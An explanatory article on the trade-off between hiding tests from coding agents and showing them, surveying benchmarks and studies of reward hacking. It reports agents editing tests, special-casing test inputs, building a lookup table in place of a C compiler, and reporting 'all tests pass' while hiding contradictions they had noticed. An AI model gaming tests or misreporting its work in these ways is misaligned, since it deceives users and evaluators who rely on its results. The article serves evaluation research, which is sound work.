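# The trade-off between hiding tests from coding agents and giving them a usable specification

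## What a test tells a coding agent

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to change software in response to a person's request, such as a bug report or a description of a new feature. The agent reads the existing code, edits it and runs it until the work appears finished. Automated tests are short programs that check whether other code behaves as it should. The agent can use them to work out what the person wants and whether the job is complete, while the people who evaluate or train the agent use them to score it.

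These two uses conflict. An agent that can read the tests may write code that fits those tests and little else. If the tests are hidden, the agent has to work from the specification, which here means everything it receives that defines what the software must do: the request, the documentation, a description of the interface, and sometimes a reference program to imitate. If the specification leaves out something the tests check, even a competent agent can fail. So anyone who builds a benchmark, a training environment or an everyday coding tool has to decide how much of the test suite the agent should see.

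### The agent's loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The agent program assembles a prompt from the user's request, a list of available tools and details of the working directory, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, which is a request to take an action such as listing a folder or running a command. The program carries out the action, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One request can lead to hundreds of these rounds. The cycle ends when the model returns a message to the user instead of another tool call, but the main product is usually the code already edited on disk.

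In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied agents whose only tool was a command line, which the model used to read and edit files and run Python.

Anthropic's *Best practices*, a guide to its agent Claude Code, warns that without a check it can run, a coding agent stops when the work looks done, and the user has to find the mistakes. With a test suite, the agent can run the tests, read the failures, edit the code and repeat until every test passes. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* says the company trained codex-1, the model behind the first research preview of Codex, to run tests repeatedly until they pass.

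### What a unit test asserts

A unit test checks one small piece of a program. It calls a function with a chosen input and asserts that some condition holds, usually that the result equals a value the test's author wrote in advance. If the condition is false, the test fails.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reproduces a good test from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic algebra. A user had reported that the function `kernS` crashed on the text `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The test passes that text to `kernS` and asserts that the result equals the expression `2*x/(x-1)`. A reviewer gave the test the best possible mark because it checks exactly what the user reported and would accept any correct fix.

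Even this test covers only one input. A version of `kernS` that handled that string and crashed on all others would pass it. Passing also depends on file and function names, which newcomers tend to overlook. A test file normally imports the functions it calls by name from a particular file. If the name or the file does not exist, the tests fail with an import error before any assertion runs, however good the code is.

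### The benchmark format

Most evaluations of coding agents on existing software follow a pattern that Jimenez and colleagues set out in *SWE-bench* (2023), a collection of 2,294 problems from 12 popular Python repositories, which hold each project's complete code and its history. Each problem starts from an issue, a public bug report or feature request, that a developer later resolved with a pull request, a proposed set of changes. The pull request contains both the fix and tests for it. The agent receives the text of the issue and the code as it was before the fix, but not the fix or the tests. When the agent has finished, the evaluator adds the tests and runs them.

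The tests fall into two groups. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and pass once the code correctly implements the requested change. Pass-to-pass tests cover existing behaviour, so they pass before the change and must still pass after it. The agent gets credit only if every test in both groups passes.

From here on, a hidden test is one whose source the agent never sees and which the evaluator normally runs only after the agent has finished. A visible test is one the agent can read and run while it works. SWE-bench hides the tests that came with the repair, but a repository usually has older tests too, and as Chen and colleagues point out, agents can run these to check their changes. Such a benchmark therefore hides mainly the tests of the new behaviour.

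A pass is good evidence of a correct change, though not proof. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) re-examined accepted solutions from three tools on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that professional developers had screened. The benchmark runs only the test files that the original pull request modified. When they ran all of each project's test files, 7.8% of the accepted solutions failed. Other solutions passed but were still wrong. In one SymPy problem, a check for imaginary coordinates rejected ordinary points whenever a setting called `evaluate` was off. The accepted solution skipped the check whenever the setting was off, so it also allowed points with imaginary coordinates.

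The format has outlasted the original benchmark. The survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) lists successors that extend the format to other programming languages, problems involving images and, in SWE-bench Pro, longer and harder tasks.

### The same tests as a reward

Developers also train agents on problems of this kind. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a numerical reward, and training makes the better-rewarded behaviour more likely. The tests supply the number. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeLift*, describe the standard recipe as all or nothing. If a task has *m* hidden tests, and *oₜ* is 1 when the finished code passes test *t* and 0 when it fails, the reward is the product

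*R* = *o₁* × *o₂* × … × *oₘ*

A single failed test makes the whole product zero. If every attempt at a task fails at least one test, they all score zero and the model can't learn which came closest. Rewarding the fraction of tests passed can distinguish these attempts, but it also gives an agent most of the reward for changing nothing, because pass-to-pass tests far outnumber fail-to-pass tests in most tasks. An agent that attempts the request risks losing some of that reward. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, training on the raw fraction collapsed quickly.

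Such training requires many tasks, which AI developers build automatically. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese model, counts more than 10,000 environments drawn from real software problems, and *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes tens of thousands, in languages from Python to PHP. DeepSeek's pipeline accepts an environment only if the original software developers' repair makes at least one failing test pass and breaks none. This is a useful check that the tests fit the repair, but it doesn't show that anyone could have worked out the required behaviour from the text of the issue. The Qwen Team, which builds its tasks in a similar way, concedes in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) that this kind of validation does not guarantee that the tests match the instruction.

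Reward hacking means passing the scored check without doing what the check was meant to measure. An agent does this when it finds the project's published fix online and copies it. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) explains that because the copy earns the same reward as an honest repair, training can reinforce copying and raise scores without improving the work.

### Four kinds of information in a visible test

A visible test gives an agent at least four separate things, though people on both sides of the argument over hidden tests tend to talk about "the tests" as a single thing to show or withhold.

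One thing a test tells a coding agent is which names and interfaces its code must use. The import line gives the function's name and the file it belongs in, and each call shows the order and type of the arguments. These choices are often arbitrary, so a good programmer who hasn't seen the test might pick a different file name and fail.

A test also clarifies ambiguous wording. "Rejects bad input" could mean raising an error, returning an empty value or printing a warning, and a test with a specific input and expected outcome shows which is meant.

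Tests also protect existing behaviour. Tests of functions that already work record what other parts of the program rely on, including undocumented behaviour. An agent that can run them finds out at once when a change in one place has broken something elsewhere.

Last, a test can signal that the work is done, and the agent's loop otherwise has no such signal. For this purpose, running the test matters more than reading it, because the agent could decide whether to continue from a pass or fail result alone.

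Hiding a test removes all four. An agent can make up part of the loss by running the repository's older tests, which still check old behaviour, or by writing its own, though those can only reflect its own reading of the request. In principle, a request can also supply some of the four without the others. For example, it can name the file a function belongs in without revealing any input the evaluator will try.

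### A constructed example

The following case is invented, to show these differences on a small scale. A repository for a music player contains a file, `player/timefmt.py`, with two functions. `format_duration` turns a number of seconds into text, so that 5400 becomes "1h30m" and 45 becomes "45s". `parse_clock` reads times such as "14:05" and raises a `ValueError`, Python's usual error for an unacceptable value, when it cannot. The request reads: "Add a function `parse_duration` that turns a string like "1h30m" into seconds and rejects malformed input." The hidden tests are these:

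```python
import pytest
from player.timefmt import parse_duration

def test_hours_and_minutes():
    assert parse_duration("1h30m") == 5400

def test_missing_unit():
    with pytest.raises(ValueError) as err:
        parse_duration("90")
    assert str(err.value) == "missing unit in duration: '90'"
```

The second test passes only if the call raises a `ValueError` whose message exactly matches the quoted text. Together, the two tests contain six expectations.

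| What the tests check | What an agent without them has to go on | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The function is named `parse_duration` | The request gives the name | Follows from the request |
| "1h30m" gives 5400 | One hour is 3,600 seconds and thirty minutes are 1,800 | Follows from the request |
| The function is in `player/timefmt.py` | `format_duration`, which does the reverse, is there | A careful reader could infer it |
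| Rejection means a `ValueError` | `parse_clock`, in the same file, raises one | A careful reader could infer it |
| "90" counts as malformed | `format_duration` always writes a unit | A careful reader could infer it, with less confidence |
| The message is "missing unit in duration: '90'" | Nothing | Can only be guessed |

The row about "90" is the debatable one. Many programs read a bare number as seconds, and a programmer who did the same here would have a fair defence, at least until someone pointed to `format_duration`. The verdicts depend on the repository as much as on the request. Without `format_duration`, a programmer would have to guess where the function belongs instead of inferring it. Auditors of real benchmarks also have to separate inference from guesswork. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a review of SWE-Bench Pro in which the investigating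 agents had access to each repository, so that they could tell ambiguity that nearby code resolves from true underspecification.

The exact message is an example of a specification gap, where a hidden test depends on something that the specification doesn't state and a careful reader couldn't infer from it. OpenAI found a real case in a task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, whose test required the precise wording of a warning that the issue never mentioned.

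Suppose an agent correctly does everything it could know to do. It puts the function in the right file, converts durations correctly and raises a `ValueError` for "90" with the message "no unit given: '90'". It passes the first test and fails the second, so under the all-or-nothing rule it scores zero, the same as an agent that wrote nothing. If it had put the function in a new file, `player/durations.py`, it would have failed both tests at the import line. An agent that can see the tests can fix either mistake in one extra round of the loop by running the tests, reading the error and changing a line.

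An agent that sees the tests could also write a `parse_duration` that raises the required message when the input is "90" and returns 5400 for everything else. That function would pass both tests and earn the full reward, but it would convert "2h" to 5400 seconds instead of 7200.

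## The case for showing agents the tests

Some developers favor showing agents the tests because of details like the error message in the music player example, which an agent could not guess but could read in one line of the test file. They see a test as a specification without the ambiguity of prose, so they think an agent that fails because it never saw that line has only failed to guess.

### Tests as an executable specification

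A written requirement can leave a decision open without anyone noticing, whereas writing a test means choosing a particular input and the result that must follow. The agent can also run the test, which is why programmers call tests an executable specification. An agent that overlooks a sentence deep in a requirements document gets no error, but if it overlooks a behaviour that a visible test covers, the next test run fails, and the error usually shows which call went wrong and what result the test expected.

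Some developers already work this way. In test-driven development, a programmer writes a failing test and then the code that makes it pass. *TDFlow* (Han, Maddikayala and colleagues, 2025) summarises two studies of the practice. Four teams at IBM and Microsoft reduced their defect density, the number of bugs relative to the amount of code, by up to 90%, while development took up to 35% longer. In an experiment with 24 professional engineers, the group that wrote tests first scored 18% higher on functional tests and took 16% longer. Han and colleagues propose that people write the tests and models write the code that passes them.

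The results from human programmers apply only partly to agents. A programmer who works test-first normally writes both the tests and the code, knows what the tests are for, and has little to gain from code that only satisfies them. An agent given somebody else's tests has only those tests, the request and the repository to work from. Test-first work also takes longer largely because of the time spent writing tests, which people would still have to do.

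Some direct evidence suggests that agents benefit from requirements they can run. *CodeSpec* (2026) describes a system for building large features with two sets of executable checks, one for behaviour and one for how the parts of the program connect. Removing both sets lowered the pass rate from 70.7% to 62.6% and the number of completed tasks from nine to seven. A difference of two tasks is small, but removing only the behaviour checks hurt performance about as much.

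### Revealing every test in NL2Repo-Bench

The effect is much larger in *NL2Repo-Bench* (Ding, Long and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 104 Python libraries. The agent starts with an empty folder and must rebuild the whole library from a requirements document. The evaluator then runs the original project's tests, and the score is the average share that pass.

The documents are unusually thorough, averaging about 18,800 tokens. Annotators ran a program to list every class and function in a library, described each one's inputs, outputs and behaviour, and added the directory layout. Python experts checked the documents, and the team tested them on agents. A senior engineer then reviewed the failures and corrected any document that had caused one. An agent with only the document should already have most of the names that a test would reveal.

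Even so, Claude Sonnet 4.5, running in Claude Code, did far better when it could see all the tests:

| Size of original library | Tasks | Average score: document only | Average score: document and tests | Fully passed: document only | Fully passed: document and tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,500 lines | 26 | 51.8% | 73.2% | 1 | 9 |
| 1,500 to 4,000 lines | 46 | 44.5% | 67.5% | 1 | 7 |
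| Over 4,000 lines | 32 | 25.1% | 35.6% | 1 | 2 |
| All | 104 | 40.2% | 59.4% | 3 | 18 |

*NL2Repo-Bench* treats the second condition as an upper bound and calls it a "cheating" scenario. The paper emphasizes that the score stayed below 60% and concludes that agents struggle to build a large, coherent program even with full guidance. The small gain on the largest libraries fits that conclusion.

The same numbers also support showing the tests. Several people had checked these documents, yet an agent working from them alone still scored 19 points lower. A common failure across the models in the benchmark was that the agent's function signatures or class attributes didn't match those in the tests. The documents were supposed to list these, so some agents probably missed them. Running the tests would have revealed the mismatch immediately.

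Visible tests might also keep agents from stopping too soon. Qwen3-Thinking declared its work finished within 100 rounds in 49% of tasks, usually when the library was still incomplete. Failing tests would have shown that work remained. But only Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran with the tests visible, so the experiment doesn't show whether less persistent models would gain more from them.

Claude Opus 5 has since scored above 59.4% without seeing the tests, and two other newer models have come close. *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) lists scores of 75.3 for Opus 5, 56.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 55.9 for Qwen3.8-Max. But an agent can have a high average and still rarely get a whole library right. *E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reran the benchmark with the document alone and no network access, so that agents couldn't download the original libraries. Opus 5 passed every test in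 22.1% of tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7.7%. Sonnet 4.5, a much older model, had reached about 17% when it could see the tests. The set-ups differ, but on this stricter measure, seeing the tests seems to have made up for much of the older model's disadvantage.

Ding, Bi and colleagues suggest that the documents may still omit requirements and that some of the tests may be too strict. They built their own benchmark so that every tested behaviour appears in the specification or follows from a standard convention. On that benchmark, Opus 5 fully completed 67.7% of tasks with the tests hidden. The tasks are different, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the result weakens the case for showing tests because a better document might supply much of what the tests supplied.

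### What tests add beyond names

Some of the gain from showing agents the tests may come from names and interfaces, which are the easiest part of a test to copy into a request. *FeatureBench* (2026), which tests agents on building substantial features in Python projects, provides a rough estimate of how much, based on a subset of 30 tasks. Its standard requests include function signatures and show where the functions belong. Without this information, Gemini 3 Pro completed one task instead of three, and GPT-5.1-Codex completed five instead of six. With this information and the tests, they completed 18 and 19 respectively.

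The agents already had the names, so something else in the tests must account for most of that jump. Poor wording in the requests is also unlikely to explain it, because a senior engineer had revised all 30 by hand, and GPT-5.1-Codex solved only one more task as a result and Gemini 3 Pro solved no more. The remaining explanations are the precise expected results, the chance to run the tests and correct mistakes, and fitting code to the tests.

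The errors in ordinary runs suggest that showing agents the tests helps partly by letting them correct mistakes. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked without the tests, its most common failure was a `NameError`, which Python raises when code uses an undefined name. Agents also guessed at the contents of other files instead of opening them. Running the tests exposes many such errors, and fixing them improves the program for any input.

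### TDFlow's division of labour

Han and colleagues built TDFlow around the tests that SWE-bench normally hides. It divides a repair among sub-agents, which are separate model sessions that each have one job and a few tools. The Explore Files sub-agent reads the issue, the failing tests and their error messages. It then looks through the repository and proposes a patch, a set of edits to the code. If the patch doesn't apply cleanly, the Revise Patch sub-agent corrects it. TDFlow then runs the tests. For each failure, a Debug One sub-agent steps through the program with a debugger and reports the cause. Explore Files uses these reports to try again from the original code.

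The cycle can repeat up to ten times. If no patch passes every test, TDFlow submits the one that passes the most new tests without breaking old ones.

On SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 problems, TDFlow solved 88.8% using GPT-4.1. Four other systems with the same model and access to the same tests solved between 47.8% and 61.0%, so how a system uses the tests matters, as well as whether it can see them. On SWE-bench Verified, TDFlow solved 94.3% using GPT-5. These scores exclude 22 Lite problems and 45 Verified problems that TDFlow couldn't run.

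TDFlow can also write proxy tests to substitute for tests it can't see. When it used these instead of the human-written tests, its score on SWE-bench Verified fell to 68.0%. Han and colleagues conclude that the remaining difficulty is writing good tests, since current models can already satisfy them.

Han and colleagues also looked for what they call test hacking, a form of reward hacking. Three programmers inspected the patches and logs from the 800 runs with human tests, using a list of 13 warning signs. These included disabled tests, code that runs only during testing, and functions that return values copied from the tests. At least two of the programmers saw a warning sign in seven cases, and the researchers counted all seven as failures.

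That is under 1%, but TDFlow makes cheating difficult. It rejects patches that touch the test folders, confines the sub-agents to the repository and repeatedly reminds them to fix the underlying problem. An agent with an unrestricted command line might behave differently. Such a checklist also catches obvious tricks more easily than repairs that are too narrow. The SymPy solution that skipped a check whenever `evaluate` was off contained no copied answer or test-only code, but it was still wrong.

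The proxy-test runs are better evidence that TDFlow isn't just fitting its code to the scoring tests, because it never saw the human tests that decided its score. Han and colleagues selected the problems where every proxy test was a valid fail-to-pass test, judged against the developers' real fix, and TDFlow solved 93.3% of them. This suggests that, given valid tests, TDFlow often writes a repair that passes other tests too. These were probably the easier problems, however, since a clear issue makes a valid test easier to write. In ordinary use, the proxy tests can't be checked this way because nobody has the real fix yet.

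### Leaving earlier tests in the repository

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, tested a more limited kind of disclosure. They turned the histories of real Python projects into chains of 20 requests, each building on the code left by the previous one. In this experiment, an agent received the next request in a chain, along with code that had passed all the tests up to that point. The repository contained the developers' tests for the earlier requests in one condition but not in the other. The tests for the new behaviour stayed hidden in both.

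With the earlier tests visible, GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 completed the next request 4 to 5 percentage points more often. The gain was about the same whether human developers or the agent itself had written the earlier code. It is smaller than the other gains, but it cut failures by more than half, because both models already succeeded about 93 to 95% of the time without the tests.

Cuadron and Gupta attribute the gain to regression protection, which let agents find out when they had broken something, and to leaked information about interfaces. The earlier tests contained names, signatures and conventions that the next request's tests also relied on. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two causes. The result also rests on two models, because Cuadron and Gupta set aside the gains and losses of two others, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, whose runs in the two conditions also differed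 in technical set-up.

The agents couldn't see the tests of the new behaviour, so they couldn't have fitted their code to them. This makes the result cleaner than the jumps in *NL2Repo-Bench* and *FeatureBench*. The visible tests still counted towards the score as pass-to-pass tests, but this overlap is fairly harmless because users generally want old behaviour to keep working. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if agents also saw the tests for the new feature.

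### Separating a clearer specification from fitting

In *NL2Repo-Bench*, *FeatureBench* and TDFlow's runs with human tests, agents could read the tests used to score their programs. The rise from 40.2% to 59.4% could reflect a clearer specification, useful feedback, code fitted to the tests, or some mixture. Large test suites make crude tricks laborious, but they don't guarantee that the agent built what the user wanted. *Building to the Test* (2026) describes agents that satisfied the available tests with a throwaway demo, while the library the user had requested was unused or missing.

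To separate these effects, an evaluator needs two sets of tests that cover the same requirements with different inputs. The agent sees set A and never sees set B. It attempts each task once with the document alone and once with the document and set A, and the evaluator scores both programs on both sets. Let *a₀* and *b₀* be the pass rates on the two sets without visible tests, and *a₁* and *b₁* the pass rates when the agent can see set A. Then:

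improvement that carries over = *b₁* − *b₀*

extra gain on the visible tests = (*a₁* − *a₀*) − (*b₁* − *b₀*)

Suppose the pass rate rises from 40% to 60% on set A, which the agent has seen, and from 40% to 55% on set B, which it hasn't. Fifteen points of the gain carry over to unseen tests, and the other five are a sign of fitting to set A. If the pass rate on set B stayed at 40%, the entire gain on set A would be suspect.

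The calculation works only if the two sets match closely. In the music player example, set A could contain the original tests for "1h30m" and "90". Set B could check that "2h" gives 7200 and that "45" produces "missing unit in duration: '45'". A program that had stored the answers to set A would fail both checks in set B. An agent that had learned the message format from the visible test could pass them, even though the request never mentioned the format, and its success would correctly count as evidence that the test made the specification clearer.

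Suppose set B also required a particular message for "1x" whose wording appeared nowhere else. Even an excellent agent would fail that test, and the calculation would count the failure as fitting, although the cause was a gap in the specification. Set B should therefore check only what an agent could work out from the request, the repository and set A.

Two more conditions would help explain any improvement that carries over. In one, the agent would receive every requirement from set A in plain prose, with no tests to run, which would measure the value of a clearer specification alone. In the other, set A would become callable hidden tests, which the agent could run but not read, and it would see only a limited result such as pass or fail. This would measure the value of feedback. Parts of this design already exist. SpecBench measures the gap between results on visible and hidden tests, and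 ImpossibleBench varies the agent's access to tests.

The evaluator should keep the model, the budget and the older regression tests the same. Each attempt should also be repeated, because the results of a few tasks in a set of 30 can change by chance. Set B also has to test the software the user asked for. If it checked only a demo's output, the throwaway programs in *Building to the Test* could pass both sets.

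## The case for keeping tests out of sight

People who want to hide the tests accept that showing them raises scores, but object that a high score then means less. Passing unseen tests is independent evidence that the software works, but an agent that has spent many rounds editing its code until the tests pass may have written code that handles only the tested cases. In the music player example, a single hidden test of "2h" would expose the function that returned 5400 for almost every input.

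In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) connect this argument to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure can stop being reliable once it becomes a target. They think the danger grows with the size of the job. Agents now write more code than a developer can review, so the developer relies on the same test results that the agent is working towards.

An agent can make its score misleading without breaking any rule, sometimes just by opening a file or responding to feedback. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) divides the problem into three steps. The evaluator leaves useful information within reach (expose), the agent uses it to raise its score (exploit), and people then take the score as proof of an ability the agent didn't need to achieve it (mislead).

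Passing a test can be weaker evidence that a program is correct when the agent has seen the test, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose half of an agent's programs are correct, every correct program passes the hidden tests, and 10% of the faulty ones pass by luck. About 91% of the passing programs are then correct. If the agent sees the tests and adjusts its faulty programs until 80% of them pass, but still only half of its programs are correct, that figure drops to 56%. Seeing the tests might also help the agent write more correct programs. If 75% were correct and 80% of the faulty ones still passed, the agent's software would be better overall, but only 79% of the passing programs would be correct, compared with 91% when the tests were hidden.

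The software company StrongDM keeps its test scenarios where its coding agents can't read them, so that the agents can't fit their code to the tests. The case for doing this depends on how often agents fit their code to tests they can see. That is hard to measure on an ordinary benchmark, because code that solves the problem gets the same score as code written only to pass the tests.

### Tests that contradict the specification

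*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters tests so that they contradict the specification. An agent that follows the specification has to fail these tests, so every pass counts as cheating.

They altered the tests in two ways. In the "one-off" version, they changed the expected result of a single test. In the music player example, this would require "1h30m" to give 5401 seconds instead of 5400. In the "conflicting" version, they kept the correct test and added a contradictory copy, so the same call had to give both 5400 and 5401.

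Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the alterations. Zhong and colleagues then ran each altered test against the developers' real fix and against the unrepaired code, and discarded the test if either one passed it. This left 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified in each version. They also altered 103 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems.

The agents could read and edit the tests, and could submit up to ten times, with feedback on failures. Their instructions were not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if they found a flawed one. Even so, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. Four other models in the main comparison cheated on 39% to 70% of the one-off tasks. Agents cheated much less on the contest problems, where GPT-5 did so on only 2.9% of the one-off versions.

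Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that behaved differently when given the tests' inputs or used in their comparisons. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, editing tests accounted for more than 79% of the cheating by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder, while GPT-5 and o3 used a wider mix of methods.

Agents cheated more often on tasks whose original versions were easy, so difficulty was not the main reason they cheated. Zhong and colleagues suggest that an agent may have to understand a complicated codebase even to cheat on a task in it.

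"Cheating" is a harsh word for some of this behaviour. In one task, Claude Sonnet 3.7 correctly repaired a scikit-learn function, worked out that the altered test made no sense, corrected the test, and said so in its final summary. It had disobeyed an explicit instruction, but the user would have received a working repair and an honest report. *EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) notes that many of the cheating cases in *ImpossibleBench* involve correcting a wrong test, which a user might welcome if the instructions hadn't forbidden it.

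The altered tests may also have been faulty. On SWE-bench, Zhong and colleagues had to discard 8.8% of the one-off alterations and 3.4% of the conflicting ones because they passed with the real fix or with no fix. They didn't check the altered contest problems this way because those had no standard solutions, so the cheating rates there are less certain.

### Full access, read-only access and no access

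Zhong and colleagues compared three levels of access on the SWE-bench tasks. In the standard setting, agents could read and change the tests. In the read-only setting, they could read the tests, but the researchers restored the original files before scoring, so editing them had no effect. In the third setting, the agents couldn't see the tests at all.

Hiding the tests brought the cheating rate close to zero but lowered scores on the unaltered tasks. Read-only access brought those scores back up and stopped cheating by agents that relied on editing the tests, such as Claude Opus 4.1. However, an agent could still write code that treated the tests' inputs as special cases. Zhong and colleagues recommend hiding the tests or making them read-only where practical.

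The experiment's design almost guarantees the near-zero rate. An agent that never sees the required value of 5401 seconds has no reason to write a program that returns it. Most of the few solutions that still passed did so because the agent had written unusually accommodating code. The experiment therefore shows that hiding tests removes an opportunity to cheat, but not that it makes agents more careful or improves their code.

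The fall in legitimate scores probably overstates how much honest work the agents lost. Some of the fall must reflect the loss of useful information, as in *NL2Repo-Bench* and *FeatureBench*, but some of the solutions that passed with visible tests may not have been legitimate. Zhong and colleagues inspected some successful runs on the original tasks that a model had flagged as suspicious, and found that most involved real cheating.

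Feedback also raised both pass rates and cheating, but by less. On average, allowing several submissions instead of one raised the pass rate on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, and cheating on the conflicting tasks from 33% to 38%. An agent that can run tests but not read them still gets this kind of feedback, so hiding the source alone may not be enough to prevent cheating.

### Clearer instructions and a way to object

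Evaluators may be able to prevent cheating without hiding the tests. Zhong and colleagues also tried changing the instructions. The loosest version told agents to implement the specification, pass all the tests and leave the test files unmodified. The strictest told them to examine the tests critically, stop if any were inconsistent with the specification, and not tailor the code to pass them. Separately, they let agents end an attempt by flagging a faulty task for human review.

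| Change | Conflicting tasks | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | Contest problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | Contest problems | o3 | Over 85% | 33% |
| Stricter instructions | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions | SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Option to flag the task | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
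| Option to flag the task | SWE-bench | o3 | 49% | 12% |

Stricter instructions nearly eliminated GPT-5's cheating on contest problems without significantly changing its scores on the original problems. They reduced cheating much less on SWE-bench, where an agent must work across many files. The option to flag a task greatly reduced cheating there by GPT-5 and o3, with a fairly small drop in ordinary performance, but it had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

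These models are now old, and some newer ones behave very differently. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) tested agents on 20 small Python tasks, each with four correct tests and one that contradicted the specification. One task asked for a palindrome checker that ignored case and punctuation, but one of its tests required the checker to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 attempts and reported the contradiction in 238 of them. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of its attempts, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65%. In later runs, Kimi K3 cheated in 69% of attempts and Gemini 3.6 Flash in all of them.

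Protecting the test files would have prevented little of the cheating. Of the 467 attempts in which an agent cheated, only 27 involved editing the tests. In the rest, the agent changed its own code to satisfy the incorrect test. The user couldn't rely on the agent's report either. The agent recognized the contradiction in its reasoning in 97% of the cheating attempts, but its final report explained it clearly in only 30%. Ozer and Nti conclude that users should treat "all tests pass" as a claim to verify, using tests the agent hasn't seen.

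However, the agent could have honestly misunderstood its instructions. Ozer and Nti had told it to follow the specification, but also that the task would be accepted when all tests passed, without saying which mattered more. They then added a sentence giving the specification priority and asking the agent to report any test that contradicted it and leave that test failing. None of the seven models cheated in the 280 attempts that followed. A good instruction can therefore prevent some of the cheating that hidden tests are meant to prevent, at least on tasks this small.

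Other recent results are mixed too. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) tested eight models on 20 tasks and concluded that recent Claude models no longer show the reward hacking that users had reported in earlier ones. But *CheatBench* (2026), whose tasks include coding, mathematical research and office work, found that leading models cheat often.

Developers could also train models not to exploit tests, but later rewards for exploiting them may undo that training. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, on a set of rules that included "Never Game an Evaluation". They then used reinforcement learning on coding tasks that an agent could pass by cheating. The models still learned to cheat on altered contest problems. Without the rules, the same reinforcement learning raised the original model's cheating rate on those problems from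 3% to 38%. This gives developers a reason to secure the tests during training, whatever values they try to teach the model.

The instruction that worked so well for Ozer and Nti also has a limit that their experiment couldn't show. Each of their tasks contained a plainly wrong test, so the agent had a contradiction to notice and report. In ordinary work, visible tests are more often correct but incomplete. An agent can pass them all, find no conflict with the specification, and still build software that fails in normal use.

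### Visible parts and hidden combinations

Zhao and colleagues built SpecBench to look for this kind of failure. Its 30 tasks ask agents to build programs ranging from a JSON parser to an operating system kernel. The reference programs are about 1,500 to 110,000 lines long. The agent receives a specification, some starter code and visible tests that each check one feature. The hidden tests mostly check those features in combination.

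For a database, separate visible tests might cover joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering groups. A hidden test could combine all three in a single query, grouping the joined rows by a column from one of the tables. The agent's specification states that people will use the features together.

Zhao and colleagues measure the visible–hidden gap, which they call the reward hacking gap:

Δ = *s*_val − *s*_test

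Here *s*_val is the program's pass rate on the visible tests, and *s*_test is its pass rate on the hidden ones. One agent's database passed every visible test and 35% of the hidden tests, so Δ = 100 − 35 = 65 percentage points. The database had separate code for each feature, and the code for grouping rows couldn't find columns that the code for joining tables had added.

Two C compilers from a single Codex run are better evidence for hiding tests. One was a real compiler of about 7,900 lines. The other looked up the expected results for the visible test programs in a built-in 2,900-line table.

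| Program | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database with separate feature code | 100% | 35% | 65 points |
| Real C compiler | 53% | 43% | 10 points |
| Lookup table in place of a C compiler | 97% | 0% | 97 points |

The agent was working inside AIDE, a search program that generates many versions and keeps the one with the best visible score. AIDE chose the lookup table over the real compiler. Anyone choosing on visible tests alone would have made the same mistake, and a few hidden tests would have been enough to prevent it.

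Across the benchmark, strong and weak models alike finished with close to the maximum score on the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. With Claude Code, the average gap between visible and hidden scores was roughly 43 to 48 points for each of the three search methods Zhao and colleagues used. Running a search for longer didn't reliably close the gap, and some of the largest gaps grew.

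Larger programs also had larger gaps. The 90th-percentile gap rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, but program length explained only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

Part of the trend may come from larger programs having fewer tests per line. Tasks under 10,000 lines have 53 visible tests on average, and tasks over 25,000 lines have 54, although their reference programs are about nine times as long. That is roughly ten visible tests per thousand lines for the small programs and just over one for the large ones. An agent building a large program can therefore make many more mistakes that no visible test would catch. Real projects have this problem too, since developers rarely test every combination of features, but it makes the trend harder to attribute to agents exploiting tests.

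### How much of the gap is reward hacking

The obvious objection to Δ is that an agent may read the whole specification and try to build what the user asked for, but be unable to make the features work together. Its program would still do better on easy tests of single features than on hard tests of combinations, and Δ would count the difference as reward hacking.

Zhao and colleagues reply that the hidden tests are fair because they add no requirements beyond the specification and visible tests, and because each task comes with a reference program that passes both suites. A program that meets the specification should therefore have no gap between its visible and hidden test results.

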